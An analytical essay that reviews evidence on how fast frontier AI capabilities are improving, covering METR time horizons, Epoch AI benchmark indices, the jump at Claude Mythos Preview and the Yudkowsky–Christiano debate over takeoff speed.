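The longest-running broad measure of what AI systems can do is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits an S-curve to the results. In its simplest form, the chance of success on a task that takes a human time *t* is

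1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *h* is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The longest horizon has grown roughly exponentially, and the doubling time has shortened. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to August. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at about 3.6 months, or 110 days. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

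Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments that AI progress would be much faster in 2025, with time horizons reaching eight hours by August as developers expanded reinforcement learning. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of a little over two hours. Several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had finished by then, and Greenblatt saw no very large jump from any of them. This is some evidence against the idea that a network will suddenly generalise far better just because developers train a bigger one.

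The most striking step between two releases came in early 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. That increase is 1.26 doublings, which would have taken 5.6 months at the 2025 pace of 135 days per doubling, so Opus 4.6 was about three months ahead of that pace.

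Even this small jump is uncertain, because METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which would put the model anywhere from behind the trend to about 14 months ahead of it.

In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. After Opus 4.6, she raised this to more than 100 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to her original guess, although the change to harder tasks makes the comparison rough. Her revision shows how easily one noisy measurement can look like a break in a trend.

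Performance on individual tasks changes much less smoothly than the horizon does. METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon can still rise steadily if successive models learn different tasks at different times, as in the averaging argument.

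How smooth the trend looks also depends on the measure. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For these systems, tasks that take a human 30 minutes were barely harder than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This can't explain the faster growth since March 2025, because the best models were already past this easier range by then.

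*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take humans. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about four months of progress at the current pace. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single model's position on it.

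### The change of pace around reasoning models

The clearest break in the trend of frontier AI progress came with reasoning models, which first appeared in late 2024. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for breaks in four measures: METR's horizon, on a logarithmic scale; the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score; an index of mathematics; and an index based on WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code with only five attempts and no outside tools.

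Combining tests requires a common scale. For mathematics, Epoch AI gave each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty *b*, and assumed that the model answers correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Progress in θ can then continue after models have mastered the easier tests.

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each of four measures and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. For three of the measures, two separate straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the others. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before the change.

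This is the nearest thing to a general jump in the record, but there are three reasons for caution. First, several smoothly accelerating curves predicted individual measures nearly as well, so the data do not clearly distinguish a jump from a gradual speed-up. Second, the three measures that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Third, no system stayed far ahead for long. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later.

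This jump also differed from a transition within a training run because it came from new methods, like many of the jumps in the AI Impacts survey. Developers began training models with more reinforcement learning and letting them use more computation on each answer. Epoch AI can't separate the effects of these changes.

By autumn 2026, the leading models were still close together. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives capabilities index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI sets the scale so that GPT-5 scores 150, which means the best score had risen by 16 points in a little over a year. At that rate, the four-point gap between first and third place equals about three months of progress. Lee also reports that GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering.

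### FrontierMath

Scores on individual tests have risen much more steeply. The best score on Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, was about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% in September 2026 and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. The two scores are not exactly comparable, because Epoch AI revised the benchmark in between.

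A rise from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months does not require a jump in mathematical ability. Suppose all the problems are equally hard and ability rises at a constant rate in the formula above. The logarithm of the odds of success, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), then goes from −2.9 to 3.7 in a straight line. The score itself follows an S-curve and climbs from 10% to 90% in about nine months:

| Months after July 2025 | Score if ability rises steadily |
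|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 6 | 48% |
| 9 | 79% |
| 12 | 94% |
| 14 | 97.6% |

These scores are calculated, not measured, but there is evidence that the real rise also took several steps. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the revised benchmark showed a significant increase in AI's mathematical ability, with Claude Fable 5 in the lead. QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, so earlier systems had together solved all the others.

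### Claude Mythos Preview

The best-documented jump in a single ability is in writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a known flaw in software. In April 2026, Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, and launched an initiative of more than $100 million to help secure important software.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Much of the difference between the two models appeared only on newer, harder tests, because both scored close to the maximum on older ones.

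Finding flaws is a separate skill, and the evidence for a jump in it is weaker. At 21 notable organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's initiative greatly increased spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited piece of software on which the maintainers had already used several AI tools.

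Epoch AI reports that an early internal checkpoint of the model was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability and well below the version that Anthropic shared in April. People outside Anthropic therefore saw a larger step than those who could test the model during its development. Mythos 5, which followed in June, was only modestly better than the April version.

A seven-month lead is far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but it had practical consequences. Earlier models could rarely write an exploit that let an attacker run any program on the target computer, while Mythos Preview often could. Wiblin argues in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that straight lines on graphs do not rule out huge jumps in practical impact.

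*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates how steady progress can have sudden effects with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. When its IQ goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper about it, but when its IQ goes from 66 to 200 at the same rate, the AI transforms society. Smooth progress at the frontier is therefore only limited reassurance about how AI will affect the world.

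### How large would a ten-year jump be?

A test based on years of past progress gets much harder to pass as progress speeds up. The table shows how much a model's time horizon would have to grow in a single jump to equal ten years of progress at each pace.

| Doubling time | Doublings in ten years | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days (historical average) | 17 | 170,000-fold |
| 185 days (2024) | 20 | 880,000-fold |
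| 135 days (2025, to August) | 27 | 140 million-fold |
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 33 | 10 billion-fold |

A 10-billion-fold increase from 27 hours would give a horizon of about 30 million years. No plausible task is that long, so in practice no system could pass the test on this measure, however powerful it was.

Much smaller leaps would still be alarming. If the next model's horizon were 100 times as long as the last one's, AI would go from tasks that take about three working days to projects that take more than a year. That is 6.6 doublings, which would have taken almost four years at the historical pace but would take only two at the current one. By AI Impacts' measure, the same leap is now a smaller discontinuity because the progress before it was faster.

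The absence of a ten-year discontinuity since 2024 is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. A fixed multiple, such as a hundredfold increase from one model to the next, would be a better test of whether a new system can do far more than people have prepared for. No recent model has made a jump that large either. The frontier's horizon has grown about 27-fold since March 2025, over many releases.

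### Gaps in the record

A benchmark can't reveal a large jump if the best models already do nearly everything in it. METR warned in 2026 that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable when measured on its older set of tasks. That set had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, according to Cotra, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few hard tasks left, small choices in the analysis matter more. METR (2026) found that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier models less.

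Harder tests take a lot of expert time to make. METR would need 3,200 hours of expert work to time two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours. If models improve faster than evaluators can write new tasks, a jump could occur above the range of every existing test.

Public results also leave out models that companies use only internally. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace. The internal models in METR's assessment of Anthropic make that interpretation much harder to defend, because they point to a general speed-up.

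A jump and an acceleration may both have occurred. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that the points fit a substantial jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. With so few models, the choice between a jump, an acceleration, or both depends heavily on which models are included and where the lines are drawn. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report.

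Benchmarks may also overstate how much useful work AI can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts. He had little comparable data from Anthropic, which may be further ahead.

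Two models with the same overall score can also differ in practice. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the capabilities index with roughly equal scores, but Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable on the work, and neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A sudden improvement in practical reliability might therefore barely move the index.

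The most basic limitation is that the record is short. METR's goes back only to models from 2019. If a ten-year jump had a 35% chance of happening in any given year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in seven years (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.049). Seven smooth years therefore can't by themselves rule out even a fairly high risk. The historical rarity of such jumps is a better reason to expect few of them, but only if AI resembles other technologies, which people who expect a sudden takeoff deny.

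### How the 2021 predictions fared

Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a prediction they disagreed about that would soon be settled. They chose whether an AI would perform at gold-medal level by 2025 in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Christiano gave this an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%.

In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Yudkowsky had given this outcome at least twice the probability that Christiano had, so he made the better forecast. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one on this evidence alone.

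The result is better evidence about the speed of progress than about its smoothness. Both men were too pessimistic about AI's mathematical ability and thought gold by 2025 was unlikely. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points, one short of gold, so the remaining step to gold was small. A forecaster who expected steady but faster progress would have done better than either man.

The main disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky remains unresolved. Christiano's test is whether world output doubles within four years before it doubles within one, and neither has happened yet. Ordinary economic growth isn't evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because he expected output to stay near its old trend until AI suddenly broke it.

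Christiano's prediction about the order of events has been more accurate. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano*, he expected AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. In 2026, systems that still failed tests of original research were already helping to build their successors. But Yudkowsky also expected weaker precursors. He doubted they would have a comparable effect on the world or give much warning.

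Both accounts allow for years of fairly smooth progress before takeoff, so the record so far should shift opinion only modestly. According to the same essay, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. If someone started there and thought a record like the present one had a 95% chance under a gradual takeoff and an 80% chance under a sudden one, Bayes' rule would lower their probability of a sudden takeoff from 33% to about 30%.
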